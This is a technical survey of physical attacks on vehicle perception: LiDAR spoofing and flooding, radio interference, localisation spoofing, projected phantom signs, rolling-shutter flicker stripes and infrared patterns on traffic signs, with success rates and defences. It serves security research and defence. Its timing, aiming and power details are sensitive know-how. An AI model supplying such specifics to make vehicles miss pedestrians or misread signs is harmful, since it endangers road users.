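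Driver monitoring, which checks whether the driver is watching the road, makes very slow reactions less likely. It would help most against attacks that take two seconds or more, such as a wide swerve at a crossroads. If a patch pushes the car over the line in 0.9 seconds, even a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds is too late, unless they recognise the patch beforehand or already have a firm grip on the wheel.

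A car could compare the lane it detects with a map to check whether the lane bends where the real one is straight. Sato and colleagues considered this more practical than adding LiDAR to ordinary cars, but noted that driver-assistance systems at the time generally did not use detailed maps. The car would also need to know its position precisely. On a local road, a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.285 m, so a position error of half a metre could hide the attack or trigger a false alarm. A 5.1 m move into the oncoming lane would be much easier to detect.

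## Laser spoofing of LiDAR on a moving vehicle

A LiDAR is a natural safeguard against the camera attacks described so far. But it works by detecting laser light, so an attacker can interfere with it by shining a laser at the sensor. This is called LiDAR spoofing, and it can add false points to a scan or make real ones disappear. The attacker has to hit a small sensor on the roof of an approaching vehicle, and some attacks also require timing accurate to a few billionths of a second.

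### Measuring distance with a pulse of light

The most common type of LiDAR measures time of flight. The sensor fires a short laser pulse, detects the echo and calculates the distance

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light and t the time between firing and echo. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each metre of range adds 6.7 ns to the round trip. An echo from 100 m away arrives after 667 ns.

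Each echo gives one point. To cover the whole scene, the sensor fires in thousands of directions in turn, for example by rotating ten times a second. It assigns each point to the direction it just fired in. If strong laser light from elsewhere enters the receiver at that moment, the false point appears in that direction, not toward the attacker.

An attacker who wants a false point 20 m ahead of the vehicle must know when the sensor fires straight ahead and deliver a pulse to it 133 ns later. A 10 ns error moves the point by 1.5 m. To fake a car, the attacker needs many such points, each with its own timing.

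The first LiDAR spoofing attack, in 2015, avoided this problem by sending the sensor's own pulses back to it. Relaying the pulses always adds time, so the false object can't appear closer than the attacker, and it appears in the attacker's direction. Later, synchronised attacks instead predicted when the sensor would fire. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, explains that a light detector registers a pulse from the sensor, and the attacker uses the known scan pattern to calculate when the next pulses will follow. According to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), an attacker can choose where the false points appear because the firing sequence is always the same.

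### Random timing and paired pulses

That explanation came from tests on the VLP-16, an older rotating sensor used in nearly all early spoofing studies. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) compared nine LiDAR models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better equipment, they placed more than 6,000 false points in chosen patterns, compared with about 200 in earlier work. But an attacker could realistically place a chosen pattern on only one of the nine models, the VLP-16.

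Many newer sensors have features that manufacturers introduced to keep neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. One is timing randomisation, in which the sensor unpredictably varies the moment of each firing. If a pulse leaves up to 100 ns earlier or later than the attacker expects, the false point lands up to 15 m in front of or behind its intended place. Because this error changes with each pulse, points meant to form the back of a car scatter instead.

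With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor sends two pulses for each measurement and varies the gap between them. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches, so an attacker who can't predict the gap can't reliably imitate the echo.

Hiding an object requires much less precision than creating one, because the attacker only has to replace the true echoes with false ones at almost any wrong distance. Sato and Hayakawa's team developed a flooding attack that fires pulses so rapidly that some arrive during nearly every measurement. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the scan pattern or firing times. The sensor typically records the strongest peak, and direct laser light is usually stronger than light reflected from a pedestrian. In tests, the attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 m, enough to hide five cars.

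Timing randomisation does little against flooding, because the attacker doesn't need to predict when the sensor will fire. Fingerprinting is more effective because two of the attacker's pulses must have the right gap between them. If the sensor tolerates a timing error of τ and the attacker's pulses are T apart, the chance of a match is roughly τ/T as long as T is longer than τ. Firing more frequently therefore produces more matches, but it also overheats the laser, which weakens each pulse. The original flooding attack got past fingerprinting only 2.1% of the time.

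*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a timed version of the flooding attack. It floods the sensor only while the sensor is scanning the object the attacker wants to hide, so the laser can cool between scans. The attacker has to know roughly when the scan reaches the object, but not when each pulse leaves. In stationary tests with a 20° window, the timed attack removed 100% of the points on one fingerprinting sensor and 96% on another, while continuous flooding removed about 20% at most. When the researchers widened the window to 60°, the figure for the second sensor fell to 38%, so the attack can't cover the whole road ahead on every sensor.

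Takami Sato led both studies and the work on the Dirty Road Patch. The 2025 study was the first to test LiDAR spoofing at ordinary driving speeds.

### Half a degree at 110 metres

Earlier demonstrations mostly used stationary sensors. Cao and colleagues attacked slowly moving targets in 2021 and 2023, and PLA-LiDAR (2023) used manual aiming from a vehicle driving alongside the target. The table follows the overview by Sato and colleagues.

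| Demonstration | Speed of the target | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|
| Five studies, 2015 to 2024 | Stationary | 1 to 10 m |
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | 0.4 km/h | 4 m |
| Cao and colleagues, 2023 | 5 km/h | 10 m |
| PLA-LiDAR, 2023 | No speed relative to the attacker | 15 m |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | 60 km/h | 110 m |

Aiming gets harder with distance because an angular error θ moves the beam sideways by D tan θ at distance D. An error of 0.5° moves the beam 9 cm at 10 m, where a wide beam can still hit the sensor, but 96 cm at 110 m, where it misses. Sato and colleagues list their beam as 60 cm wide. If it is that wide at the target, the aim can be off by at most 30 cm, or 0.16° at 110 m.

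Motion matters more at close range. Suppose the sensor moves at speed v along a straight line that passes the attacker at a distance a to the side. When it still has a distance D to travel to the closest point, its direction as seen by the attacker changes at a rate of

va/(a² + D²).

With a = 3.5 m and a speed of 60 km/h, the direction to the vehicle changes by 0.3° per second at 110 m, 8° per second at 20 m and 30° per second at 10 m. If the aim lags by a tenth of a second, the beam is 5 cm off at 110 m and about half a metre off at 10 m. A position close to the lane helps the attacker because the vehicle approaches almost head-on. From 20 m to the side, the direction would change about five times as fast as from 3.5 m when the vehicle is 50 m away.

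The attacker also has to find the sensor. Sato and colleagues trained an image detector to recognise a LiDAR in ordinary camera images, which worked at 5 m but failed at 10 m. An infrared camera did much better because a LiDAR constantly emits infrared light, which reveals its position. In stationary indoor tests, this method found three different sensors at least 90% of the time at up to 20 m, and the researchers used it from 110 m in the road tests.

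### A pedestrian beside the road

The researchers rented a straight, flat private road, where a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 m outside the lane. The spoofing equipment stood 10 m further down the road, also 2 m from the lane. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and evaluated the data from 70 m onwards.

The researchers used continuous flooding against the Livox Horizon, a newer sensor that is not among the models they identified as having fingerprinting. They used the timed version against the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table shows the results at 60 km/h and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

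| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: found without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: found without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

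On the Horizon, the attack succeeded in at least 96% of cases at every speed until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is about the braking distance from 60 km/h. Within 20 m, its success rate ranged from 59% to 97% and was highest at 50 and 60 km/h. This suggests that slow aiming did not cause the failures, since it should have affected the fastest runs most. They may have occurred because a nearby pedestrian returns stronger echoes, which are harder to overpower.

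Sato and colleagues estimate that the detector failed only when the attack removed at least 95% of the pedestrian's points. Beam width therefore mattered. At 60 km/h and a distance of 20 to 30 m, the final set-up removed 97% of the points, while one with a much smaller beam removed 61%.

Each percentage is based on few scans. At ten scans a second, the LiDAR on a car moving at 60 km/h makes six scans in 10 m, so four runs give about 24 scans for each row of the table. A 96% success rate would mean one failure. Even if the scans were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%. The consistent results across six speeds are stronger evidence than any single percentage.

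### What 50% success means

The AT128's result between 20 and 30 m is weak evidence that fingerprinting protects pedestrians at close range. The detector found only 49% of pedestrians at that distance even without an attack, and Sato and colleagues don't define "attack success rate" for the driving tests.

The researchers may have measured success as the drop in detections relative to the normal rate. A 50% success rate between 20 and 30 m would then mean that detections fell from 49% to about 25% of scans. If success simply meant the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack would have had no measurable effect at that range, where the detector would have missed the pedestrian in 50% of scans with the attack and 51% without it. Within 10 m, the attack would have reduced misses from 68% to 27%, which is implausible.

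Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to scans in which their equipment failed to register the sensor's light, so the timed attack did not start. Better equipment could reduce these failures. The high number of normal misses is a separate problem and may be due to the detector, which came from Baidu Apollo rather than from Livox, which publishes one specifically for the Horizon. The 50% therefore does not show that fingerprinting kept the pedestrian visible.

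The results beyond 50 m are much clearer and matter more for a car at 60 km/h. At that range, the detector always found the pedestrian when there was no attack, and the attack always succeeded. With the mean latency that He and Shi measured, the car has to start reacting about 28.5 m before the pedestrian. In a normal approach, the car makes about 12 scans between 70 and 50 m, and by 50 m the tracker has a firm track. After that, the tracker can usually keep the track even if the detector misses half the scans. With R = 6, the chance of losing the track over any six given scans is about 2%.

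The attack prevents that early track, so the tracker has to start one between 50 and 30 m, where the detector is weaker even without interference and the attack still succeeds at least 87% of the time. By the time the success rate falls to 50%, a car at 60 km/h has almost no distance left to react. A car at 30 km/h needs only about 9 m, so the attack's lower success rate at short range would give it a real chance to react in time.

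### Stopping for a wall and driving into a car

The driver in these runs did not respond to the LiDAR's data. For closed-loop tests, Sato and colleagues used a small driverless development vehicle that ran Autoware.

The researchers placed an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before the dummy. With continuous flooding, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it at up to 5 km/h, a speed the researchers chose to avoid damage. At that speed, the vehicle needs only 14 cm to brake and covers another 70 cm during half a second of latency. The attack therefore had to hide the dummy for almost the whole approach, which lasted well over 20 seconds. In this respect, the test was harder for the attacker than one at 60 km/h, although aiming was easier.

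In the second test, the researchers used a synchronised attack to create a false wall. The vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, the highest speed the site allowed, and stopped before the wall. It stayed there until the attack ended, so such an attack could block a road even if nobody on board was deceived.

Both closed-loop tests used the VLP-32c, an older sensor with a predictable scan pattern. Sato and colleagues tested sensors with newer protective features only in runs with a human driver or in stationary tests. The vehicle's LiDAR software grouped neighbouring points into objects, a simpler method than the neural networks in the pedestrian tests. Sato and colleagues don't report how often they repeated either closed-loop test.

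The researchers also created a false wall in front of the human-driven car at 60 km/h, again on the VLP-32c. The wall contained about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 m away, where the car would have to react, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 m. The point counts and the slower test suggest that a self-driving car might brake hard even if the wall appeared in only a few scans, but this run did not test that because the human driver ignored the wall.

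The aiming system turned only from side to side. Sato and colleagues set its vertical aim in advance, which required a flat road and a known, constant sensor height. If the road's slope changed by 0.5°, the beam would miss vertically at 110 m, just as a 0.5° sideways error makes it miss horizontally. They argue that high speeds usually occur on flat, straight roads and that a taller beam would help, but they did not test the system on a hill or a bend.

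A vehicle with several LiDARs would not necessarily be safer, because each one usually scans its own area and an attacker could aim at the one covering the object. Cameras and radar are a better check if the driving software gives their data enough weight. Robotaxi companies may also have unpublished countermeasures. Before publication, the researchers informed companies developing Level 3 and 4 vehicles with LiDAR.

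### Interference through the sensor's wiring

An attacker can also disturb a LiDAR without a laser. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used radio-frequency interference, which the sensor's internal wiring picks up like an antenna. In tests on five commercial LiDARs, the interference shifted distances by up to 10 cm, removed points, created false ones or switched the sensor off.

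An attacker can switch the sensor off by exploiting its safety functions. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature, voltage and motor because a fault could, for example, leave the laser pointing at one spot long enough to injure someone's eyes. False signals in the monitoring circuit can trigger the same shutdown as a real fault, and the sensor stays off until someone restarts it.

The attacker must know the LiDAR model and test a similar sensor beforehand, but does not have to aim precisely. The range is much shorter than a laser's. Jin and colleagues report hiding an object with a device 5 m from the sensor. If that is near the limit, a device 3.5 m to the side of the sensor's path is in range for about 7 m of road. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers this in 0.4 seconds, or four scans. With R = 6, a tracker would keep an object through that gap.

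Shutting down the sensor needs no sustained contact, so a short range limits this attack less. But a driving system can notice a missing sensor much more easily than a missing pedestrian, and can slow down or stop. The threat model also includes an attacker who follows the vehicle or waits near a red light. In both cases the vehicle may stay within range for many seconds.

### Moving the vehicle's own position

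Many driverless vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software shifts and rotates each new scan until its walls, poles and kerbs line up with an earlier scan or a map, and the shift shows how far the vehicle has moved. False points can distort this alignment. Earlier attacks worked mainly in open places, because real structures in a street or a building usually outweighed the false points.

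*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by changing the shape and movement of the false points. Earlier attacks placed a curved wall around part of the scene, which pulled the alignment in several directions at once. The new attack uses a flat wall or a corner, which concentrates the error in one direction. It also moves the false wall towards or away from the sensor from scan to scan. If the wall moves too far between scans, the software rejects it as a mismatch, so the attack works best just below that limit.

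In simulations on recorded routes, Nagata and colleagues placed attackers at 100 positions on each of three courses and tested three localisation programs. The attack caused a position error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. Far smaller errors can be dangerous, since in the Dirty Road study a drift of less than 0.3 m was enough to reach the lane line on a local road.

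Nagata and colleagues ran the physical test indoors with a VLP-16 LiDAR on a platform like a small mobile robot. The success rate was close to 100%, but this came from processing the recorded data 100 times with different random starting values, not from 100 separate drives. The attacker must know the scan pattern, and the researchers expect timing randomisation to be an effective defence. Their results are therefore most relevant to older sensors.

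They also propose a defence that compares the LiDAR's estimate with data from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion and do not depend on outside light. If the two disagree too much, the system ignores the LiDAR and relies on inertial data until the attack ends. In simulation, the defence detected 97% of the errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

Inertial navigation can bridge only a short gap. If the estimated heading is wrong by 1°, a car at 60 km/h drifts 0.29 m sideways in one second, which is the whole margin on a local road. With a 0.1° error, it would drift 0.19 m in the 6.6 seconds it takes to cover 110 m. Whether the defence keeps the car in its lane therefore depends on how long the attacker can hold the beam on the sensor. The system also needs suitable alarm settings, which are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

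### Recovering the hidden echoes

Flooding leaves a conspicuous pattern of random points, which Sato and colleagues expect software could detect easily. They suggest that the vehicle slow down when it detects the attack. A car travelling at 60 km/h that recognised the attack 70 m from a pedestrian would have more than enough room to stop. But an attacker could then easily stop vehicles, much as with the false wall. A better defence would recover the true scene so that the vehicle could keep driving.

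*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that flooding does not remove the true echo, which the receiver still picks up as a smaller peak among the false ones. An ordinary LiDAR keeps only the selected peak and discards the rest of the waveform (the full received signal), so later software cannot recover the object.

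Many newer sensors fire several lasers at once, which helps to separate true echoes from false pulses. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses appear in all of the receivers at once. The true echoes differ because each laser hits something at a different distance. Subtracting the average of all the waveforms leaves too many false peaks and weakens the true ones, and it recovered at most 46% of the points in simulated attacks. Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to mark the false pulses, and it recovered 83% to 90% of the points when several lasers fired together.

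They then tested it on a specially adapted sensor that outputs full waveforms. When the sensor was stationary, the network restored 92% of the vehicles that the attack had hidden. In three driving sequences at up to 30.5 km/h, it restored 73%. They could not repeat the drives without an attack, so it is unclear how many of the remaining vehicles the detector would have missed anyway.

A recovery rate of 73% may be enough for a tracker. If the scans are independent, the chance of getting four detections in a row within 20 scans is 93%. At ten scans a second, a car moving at 60 km/h travels 33 m in that time. The network processed about 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so it would add around 30 ms of delay, or half a metre of travel. The larger obstacle is that most sensors do not provide access to the waveform.

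Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, instead try to reject false pulses inside the sensor. Their chip extends fingerprinting from the gap between two pulses to their relative strength. For each shot, the sensor chooses a random gap Δt and a random strength ratio r. It accepts a returning pair with gap Δt′ and ratio r′ only if

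|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same object, so distance and surface weaken them equally and the ratio survives. An attacker who floods the sensor may match the gap by chance, but would also have to match the ratio. A longer code of many pulses would be harder still to imitate, but it would need more laser power, which eye safety limits, or leave less power for long-range measurement.

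In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, the sensor kept 73% of its points under attack with the defence and none without it. That should be enough for detection if a detector fails only when about 95% of a pedestrian's points are gone, as in Sato and colleagues' road tests. However, Nonaka and colleagues did not run the complete defence on the chip. They scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards. They tested only continuous flooding, not an attack designed to match both properties. The prototype also detected dark objects reliably only up to 50 m, while a car at 100 km/h needs about 70 m to react and stop, even with hard braking.

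The new fingerprint would not stop an attacker who sends the sensor's own pulses back to it, as in the 2015 attack, because the copies have the right gap and ratio.

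## Brief and flickering light against cameras

An attacker can use light to exploit a camera's timing, much as they can use laser pulses to exploit a LiDAR's. They can show a false object long enough for software to detect it but too briefly for most drivers to notice. Most vehicle cameras also read out an image one row at a time, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see can produce coloured stripes in the image.

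### A stop sign lasting half a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with brief "phantoms", their term for flat images that a system mistakes for real objects. They used a Tesla Model X with two generations of onboard computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but doesn't control the car. An earlier study, *MobilBye* (2019), tested a Mobileye system with traffic signs projected from a drone and examined the effects of distance and surrounding light.

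To find out how long a phantom has to last, the team put a white screen 2 m in front of a Model X and projected stop signs onto it for between one video frame (41 ms) and 24 frames (one second). The car detected all 105 signs that lasted longer than 416 ms, so the result is well supported for a car facing a screen at close range. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises press coverage of the study, gives durations of 0.42 seconds for Tesla and 0.125 seconds for Mobileye.

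If the cameras take 30 images a second, these times correspond to about 12 and 4 images. A car at 60 km/h covers 6.9 m in 416 ms, which is a small part of the approach.

The team also drove the Model X on closed roads. With cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h), the car braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road but slowed only to 14 mph (23 km/h). The team did not limit this projection to a split second. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a second test, in which a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road played an advertisement that showed a stop sign for 500 ms. The car, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the road.

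Unless the car was moving very slowly, it can't have finished braking while the sign was visible, because even hard braking at 7 m/s² reduces speed by only about 13 km/h in half a second. The software must have acted on a stored detection, and spatial memorisation would help such brief false signs work in the same way.

The exact duration is uncertain. Nassi and colleagues describe the 500 ms as nine consecutive frames, which would mean an unusual rate of 18 frames a second. At 24 frames a second, nine frames last 375 ms. The project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* gives 125 ms for the Tesla's stop, but that may be the Mobileye threshold, given by mistake.

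The television also complicates the test because it was a real object in the car's path and could itself have made the car stop. *Demo* mentions no run with the unaltered advertisement to rule this out. The phantom is the more likely cause, since the car did identify a stop sign. A real billboard would stand beside the road, farther from the car's path.

Size and distance also limit the attack. A 42-inch screen is about 52 cm high, so the phantom was smaller than a standard stop sign. A sign 25 cm wide at 10 m covers as many pixels as one 75 cm wide at 30 m, by the pinhole relation. A small phantom can therefore pass for a real sign farther away, but the car must be close to the screen for the image to be large enough to detect.

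The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not confirm a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked for anything the camera reported. This policy is reasonable when a sensor misses a real pedestrian, but it prevents a second kind of sensor from protecting against attacks that make false objects appear.

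As a defence, the team proposed GhostBusters, which checks each detected object using only the camera image. Four small neural networks separately assess the object's light, surface, context and depth, and another model combines their results. For example, a stop sign shown in an advertisement has the right shape but the wrong surroundings. The team used separate networks because a single one might come to rely on one feature and fail when that feature was missing.

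*Phantom of the ADAS* reports a true-positive rate of 99.4% for GhostBusters, with no false positives. In tests with seven sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the attack's success rate from 81–99.7% to 0.01%. The 99.4% is probably the share of real signs accepted, because if it were the share of phantoms caught, about 0.5% of attacks would still succeed, rather than 0.01%. GhostBusters would then reject six real signs in a thousand, which matters little if the car takes many images of each sign.

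Ignoring any sign that lasts less than a second would be a simpler defence, but it would also delay the response to real signs.

### Thirty-one microseconds a row

Flickering light works on a much shorter timescale. Most vehicle cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of an image one after another. A camera that reads 1,080 rows in 1/30 of a second takes about 31 microseconds per row. If its focal length is 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm high and about 19 m away spans 40 rows, which the camera reads in about 1.2 milliseconds.

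If a lamp lighting the sign changes colour during those 1.2 ms, the upper and lower parts of the sign have different colours in the camera image. People can't see flicker faster than about 50 to 90 times a second, so the sign looks evenly lit to a driver.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the effect mathematically. Let τ be the time between the starts of two rows, T the exposure time of each row, and f(t) the brightness of the lamp at time t, from 0 to 1. For a surface of uniform colour, the brightness of row v is

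a + b·g(v), with g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt,

where the integral runs from vτ to vτ + T. The constant a comes from daylight and b from the lamp at full strength. Each row therefore records the average of the lamp's flicker over its own exposure.

This averaging blurs the stripes. Even an instantaneous flash reaches every row being exposed at that moment, about T/τ rows. On a sign 40 rows tall, an exposure of 1/2000 of a second spreads the flash over 16 rows, which leaves room for two or three stripes. At 1/1000 of a second the flash covers 32 rows, most of the sign, and at 1/500 it covers 65, so the whole sign changes colour together. A more distant sign covers fewer rows and so has room for fewer stripes.

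The stripes also drift unless the light follows the camera's frame timing. If the light pattern repeats every P seconds and the camera starts a frame every F seconds, the stripes move by (F − P)/τ rows per frame. A 0.1% mismatch moves them by about one row per frame, or 32 rows in a second, most of the sign's height. The software then receives a different pattern every few frames and may give a different answer each time.

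Matching the camera's frame rate stops the stripes from drifting but does not determine where they appear. To control their position, the attacker also has to know when each frame starts. This is far easier than the nanosecond timing that a LiDAR requires, because an error of 10 µs moves a stripe by only a third of a row.

As the car approaches, the sign grows and moves upwards in the image, so the pattern has to start earlier in each frame and last longer. Daylight weakens the stripes because it brightens the scene without adding to the lamp's light. The lamp has more effect in dim light, but the camera may need a longer exposure, which blurs the stripes. The attack therefore works best when there is enough light for a short exposure but too little to overwhelm the lamp.

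### From still images to a moving car

In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Athena Sayles and colleagues lit a scene with flickering LEDs so that a network misclassified images of the objects in it. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier attacks of this kind worked on single images in controlled surroundings and did not give stable results over a sequence of images.

In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Sebastian Köhler and colleagues shone a laser directly into the camera, and the resulting stripes hid up to 75% of objects from a detector. They tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the vehicle braked noticeably later for a pedestrian or cyclist.

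*Rolling Colors* (2022), by Chen Yan and colleagues, used a laser to put a stripe of one colour across a traffic light in the camera's image, so that the software misjudged which light was on. The researchers set the length of the laser pulse according to the camera's frame time but did not synchronise it with the start of each frame, so they couldn't choose the stripe's vertical position.

The stripe's position matters because a traffic light is small in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lamp 30 cm high covers 10 rows at 30 m. A stripe 200 rows high, at a random position in each frame, covers the whole lamp in about 18% of frames. If the laser matches the frame rate exactly but starts at a random moment, the stripe stays at the same height and may miss the lamp for a long stretch of the approach. A laser aimed directly at the camera also has to hit a small, moving lens, as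 in LiDAR spoofing.

Guo and colleagues avoided the aiming problem by lighting the sign instead of the camera. Their system, GhostStripe, measures the distance to the approaching car, calculates the sign's position and size in the camera's image, and adjusts the flicker to match. One version needs no access to the car and keeps the stripes that the flicker creates in the image steady, but the attacker can't choose which wrong sign the software reads. The other version gives the attacker that choice, but someone must first attach a sensor to the camera's power cable, for example during maintenance.

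The researchers mounted a camera from Baidu Apollo's reference design behind the windscreen of a real car and drove it towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h on a partly cloudy day. The camera saw the whole sign from 32 m to 10 m away. The table shows the average results. For the versions with a sensor on the camera, the last column counts only results that matched the wrong sign the attacker chose.

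| Light on the sign | Frames with any wrong reading | Frames with the main or chosen wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Flicker without timing control, as in Sayles and colleagues | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, no access to the car | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe with a sensor on the camera | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |
| The same, but set for one fixed distance | 48.2% | 35.3% |

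The widely quoted success rate of "up to 94%" comes from the best run without access to the car. The averages are lower but still show that timing is essential. When the attack wasn't timed, the software misread the sign in more than half of the frames, but its readings kept changing. A driving system that waits for consistent readings might ignore these results or recognise a fault.

The flicker changed only how the software read the sign. The detector still found the sign and drew an accurate box around it, so a defence that looks for suddenly vanishing signs would not help. Guo and colleagues trained the classifier themselves, and no driving software acted on its readings. They found no public driving system that responds to traffic signs it detects on the road, as opposed to traffic lights.

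### Where GhostStripe's distances fall

The researchers measured the attack's success for each metre of the approach, using the version with a sensor on the camera. When the sign first came into view, the software misread it in 77.6% of frames and gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 46.7%. Within 25 m, these rates were above 97% and 80%. A car at 30 km/h needs only about 9 m to react and stop, which is well within the range where the attack was strong. At 60 km/h, the car has to recognise a stop sign at about 28.5 m, where the attack was weaker.

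Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker results at long range: the lamp's light fades with distance, and the sign covers fewer rows. The second reason is more convincing, because daylight reflected from the sign fades over the same distance. The lens also helped the attacker. Its focal length was about 4,000 pixels, so a sign 75 cm high covered 94 rows even at 32 m. On a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign would cover only 23 rows.

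In a scale model with a fixed camera, the attack worked over the whole range of distances when the exposure was 1/750 of a second or less. At 1/500, it worked only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 m, and at 1/250 the wrong reading the attacker had chosen never appeared. Guo and colleagues argue that vehicle cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 to avoid motion blur. This is plausible in daylight but less certain at dusk.

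The team also drove at 20 and 30 km/h and found no clear relation between speed and success. Speed can still matter, however. Suppose the sign is 1 m higher than the camera and the system corrects its timing a tenth of a second late. When the car is 10 m away, the stripes are misplaced by about 11% of the sign's height at 30 km/h and 22% at 60 km/h. The researchers designed the version with a sensor to tolerate only about 10%. They expect very high speeds to require shorter delays.

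The attack's success also depended on the type of sign. With a fixed camera 16 m away and an attacker who knew the network's internals, the version without access to the car made the software misread a stop sign in 89.8% of frames, but a yield sign in only 54.8%. When the attacker could only query the network, the rate for the yield sign fell to zero. The sign's triangular shape probably makes it harder to disguise with horizontal stripes.

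A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would prevent the stripes, and a camera that reads its rows in random order would scatter them. Both would add cost. A second camera with a different lens or exposure would usually record a harmless pattern, because the attacker adjusts the light to one camera. The second camera protects the vehicle only if the software gives it enough weight. Apollo's traffic-light recognition, for instance, uses its long-range camera by default and the wide-angle one as a backup.

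### Infrared light on a sign

An attacker can also put a pattern on a sign using light that people can't see. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which has a slightly longer wavelength than visible red, and mostly record it as red. The attacker doesn't need to synchronise the light with the camera because the pattern stays on the sign.

Takami Sato and colleagues used this effect in *Invisible Reflections* (2024). They shone an infrared laser onto part of a traffic sign, and that part looked purple or magenta to a camera without an infrared filter. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can use the laser to make software misread a sign but can't choose what it reads instead. Its attack uses a lamp to project a detailed infrared pattern, which lets the attacker choose which sign the software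 reads.

The researchers tested ten patterns outdoors with a fixed camera, placed 4 m from the sign for attacks meant to make it misread and 7 m away for attacks meant to hide it. They then mounted a camera at the height of a car's rear-view mirror and drove past the sign, starting 30 m away.

| Aim of the attack | Fixed camera (share of patterns) | 10 km/h (share of frames) | 30 km/h (share of frames) |
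|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a speed limit | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Raise a speed limit | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Turn a stop sign into a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Cause any wrong reading | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The moving tests are better evidence because they cover many sizes and angles and include motion blur. But the only result given for each kind of attack at each speed is an average, so it is unclear whether the hiding attack worked at the distances where a car has to start braking.

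Zimmer and colleagues argue that the misreadings are too consistent to be caught by defences that look for sudden changes between frames. In one drive, the classifier gave the chosen wrong reading in 162 of 163 frames. However, they cropped each image to the sign before classifying it, so these results do not include possible errors in detecting the sign.

Surrounding light severely limits the attack. Both the fixed and the moving outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux on the sign, while direct sunlight can exceed 100,000 lux. In digital tests with German signs, the success rate for lowering a speed limit fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux. The attack is therefore suited to dusk, heavy cloud or deep shade. Headlights are too weak to interfere, since European rules limit their light at the height of a sign to about 22 lux at 9 m.

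### What an infrared filter changes

A filter in front of the sensor blocks the infrared light, so the pattern disappears from the image. This solves the problem more completely than any of the software defences. Zimmer and colleagues argue that manufacturers often omit such filters because infrared light helps cameras detect lane markings and work in the dark. They say that systems from Tesla, Mobileye and Mercedes lack filters or remain sensitive to near-infrared light.

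The researchers tested the attack on cameras without infrared filters and on networks they had trained themselves. They did not show that a production car misreads an infrared pattern. The attack also works in dim conditions, when a manufacturer has the most reason to want infrared light, so a filter used only in bright daylight would give little protection.

Sato's team proposed detecting attacks by the grainy pattern that laser light leaves on a surface, but an ordinary lamp doesn't produce this pattern. Zimmer and colleagues therefore count the separate shapes on a sign, since a projected pattern adds many. With fixed cameras, this reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%. In images from the moving car, 25.3% of attacks still succeeded, probably because distant signs were too small for the software to separate the shapes. The defence also reduced the share of unaltered signs read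 correctly to 96.6%.

### Production cars since the phantom tests

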